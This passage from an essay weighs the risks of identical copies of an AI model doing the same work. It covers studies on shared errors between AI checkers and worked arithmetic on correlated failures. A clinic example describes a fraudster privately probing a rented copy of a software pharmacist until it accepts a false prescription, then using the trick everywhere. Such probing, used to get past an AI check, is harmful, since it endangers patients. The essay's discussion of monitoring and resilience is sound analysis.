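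Those results may be too optimistic for a firm that can already use the best model. Yang and colleagues used three small models, and their score for identical agents was the average of the three models' separate results. Some of the gain from mixing could therefore have come from adding a stronger model to the group. Chen found that a varied group did better than repeated attempts by one model when the members were equally good, but that combining models seldom beat using the best one alone.

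Choosing a checker from a rival developer may also help less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the models' judgments.

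A short calculation explains why the effect is so small. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of r, the probability that both accept it is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If r stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, the share falls to 6.8%. An owner might therefore gain more by buying a more accurate checker than by buying one that makes less similar mistakes.

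Further training can teach copies of a model different skills, but the copies may keep many of the same weaknesses. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models with the same basic architecture chose the same wrong answer about eight percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs with different architectures. The difference is modest mainly because models with different architectures also agreed often.

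Giving the checker different information and tools may be a better remedy than using a different AI. The judge needed only to open a 3D model to notice that GPT-5.5's picture of a bathroom was misleading. If one software accountant prepares a company's accounts, an identical copy could check them against the bank's records and find a missing payment. It might miss the payment too if it only reread the same spreadsheet.

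Separate memories would help for a similar reason, since copies that had worked for different clients would notice different things. But Patel's firm would keep merging what its copies learned, which would remove those differences. It could preserve some of them by immediately merging facts, such as a client's new address, but letting research teams follow their own hunches for longer.

### What sameness is good for

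Employers often want workers to be alike. A bank customer expects the same answer from every branch, and a client who liked one of Dora's contracts can order another with confidence. Copies that think alike can also hand unfinished work to each other with less explanation.

Workers' weaknesses are easier to predict when the workers are alike. In his speculative notes *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, Branwen imagines a world of biological clones in which each family knows its members' illnesses and bad habits before they appear. Schools can prepare for misunderstandings that thousands of identical pupils have already had. He estimates that experiments on clones might need only a tenth or a hundredth as many subjects, because differences between people would obscure the results less.

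The disadvantage is that discoveries about one family might not apply to anyone else. Branwen jokes that scientists in his imagined world could cure cancer "in Mikes", as ours can in mice. An owner of copied lawyers might likewise discover that Dora writes better contracts if she reads the client's complaints first. That would help every copy of Dora but might not help Carla.

### One flaw everywhere at once

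Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people often compare shared algorithms to fields of identical crops, which a single disease can destroy. Their own result shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm in ordinary conditions, but an unexpected fault could do much more harm.

Suppose 1,000 clinics each use a software pharmacist that has a 1% chance of developing a dangerous fault in any year. If the faults are independent, about ten clinics have to close in a typical year, and their neighbours can take the patients. If every clinic uses a copy of the same pharmacist, most years have no closures, but about once a century all 1,000 clinics close together and the patients have nowhere to go. The average number of closures is the same in both cases.

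Deliberate attacks add to the danger. A fraudster who can rent a copy of the pharmacist can practise on it in private until he finds a false prescription it accepts. He can then use the same trick at every clinic on the same day.

Even a little variety would give a lot of protection. If half the clinics used a second pharmacist with unrelated faults, the chance of losing all of them in one year would fall from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The chance of losing exactly half would be about one in 50. Since models from different developers share many errors, two real products would probably offer less protection.

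Someone would also have to pay for the second pharmacist. If it cost 5% more to run, each clinic would save money by choosing the cheaper one and relying on its neighbours to use the other. An insurer that covered many clinics would have a reason to prevent this, because it would have to pay if they all closed at once. It could charge more to clinics that used the most common pharmacist, if they told it which one they used.
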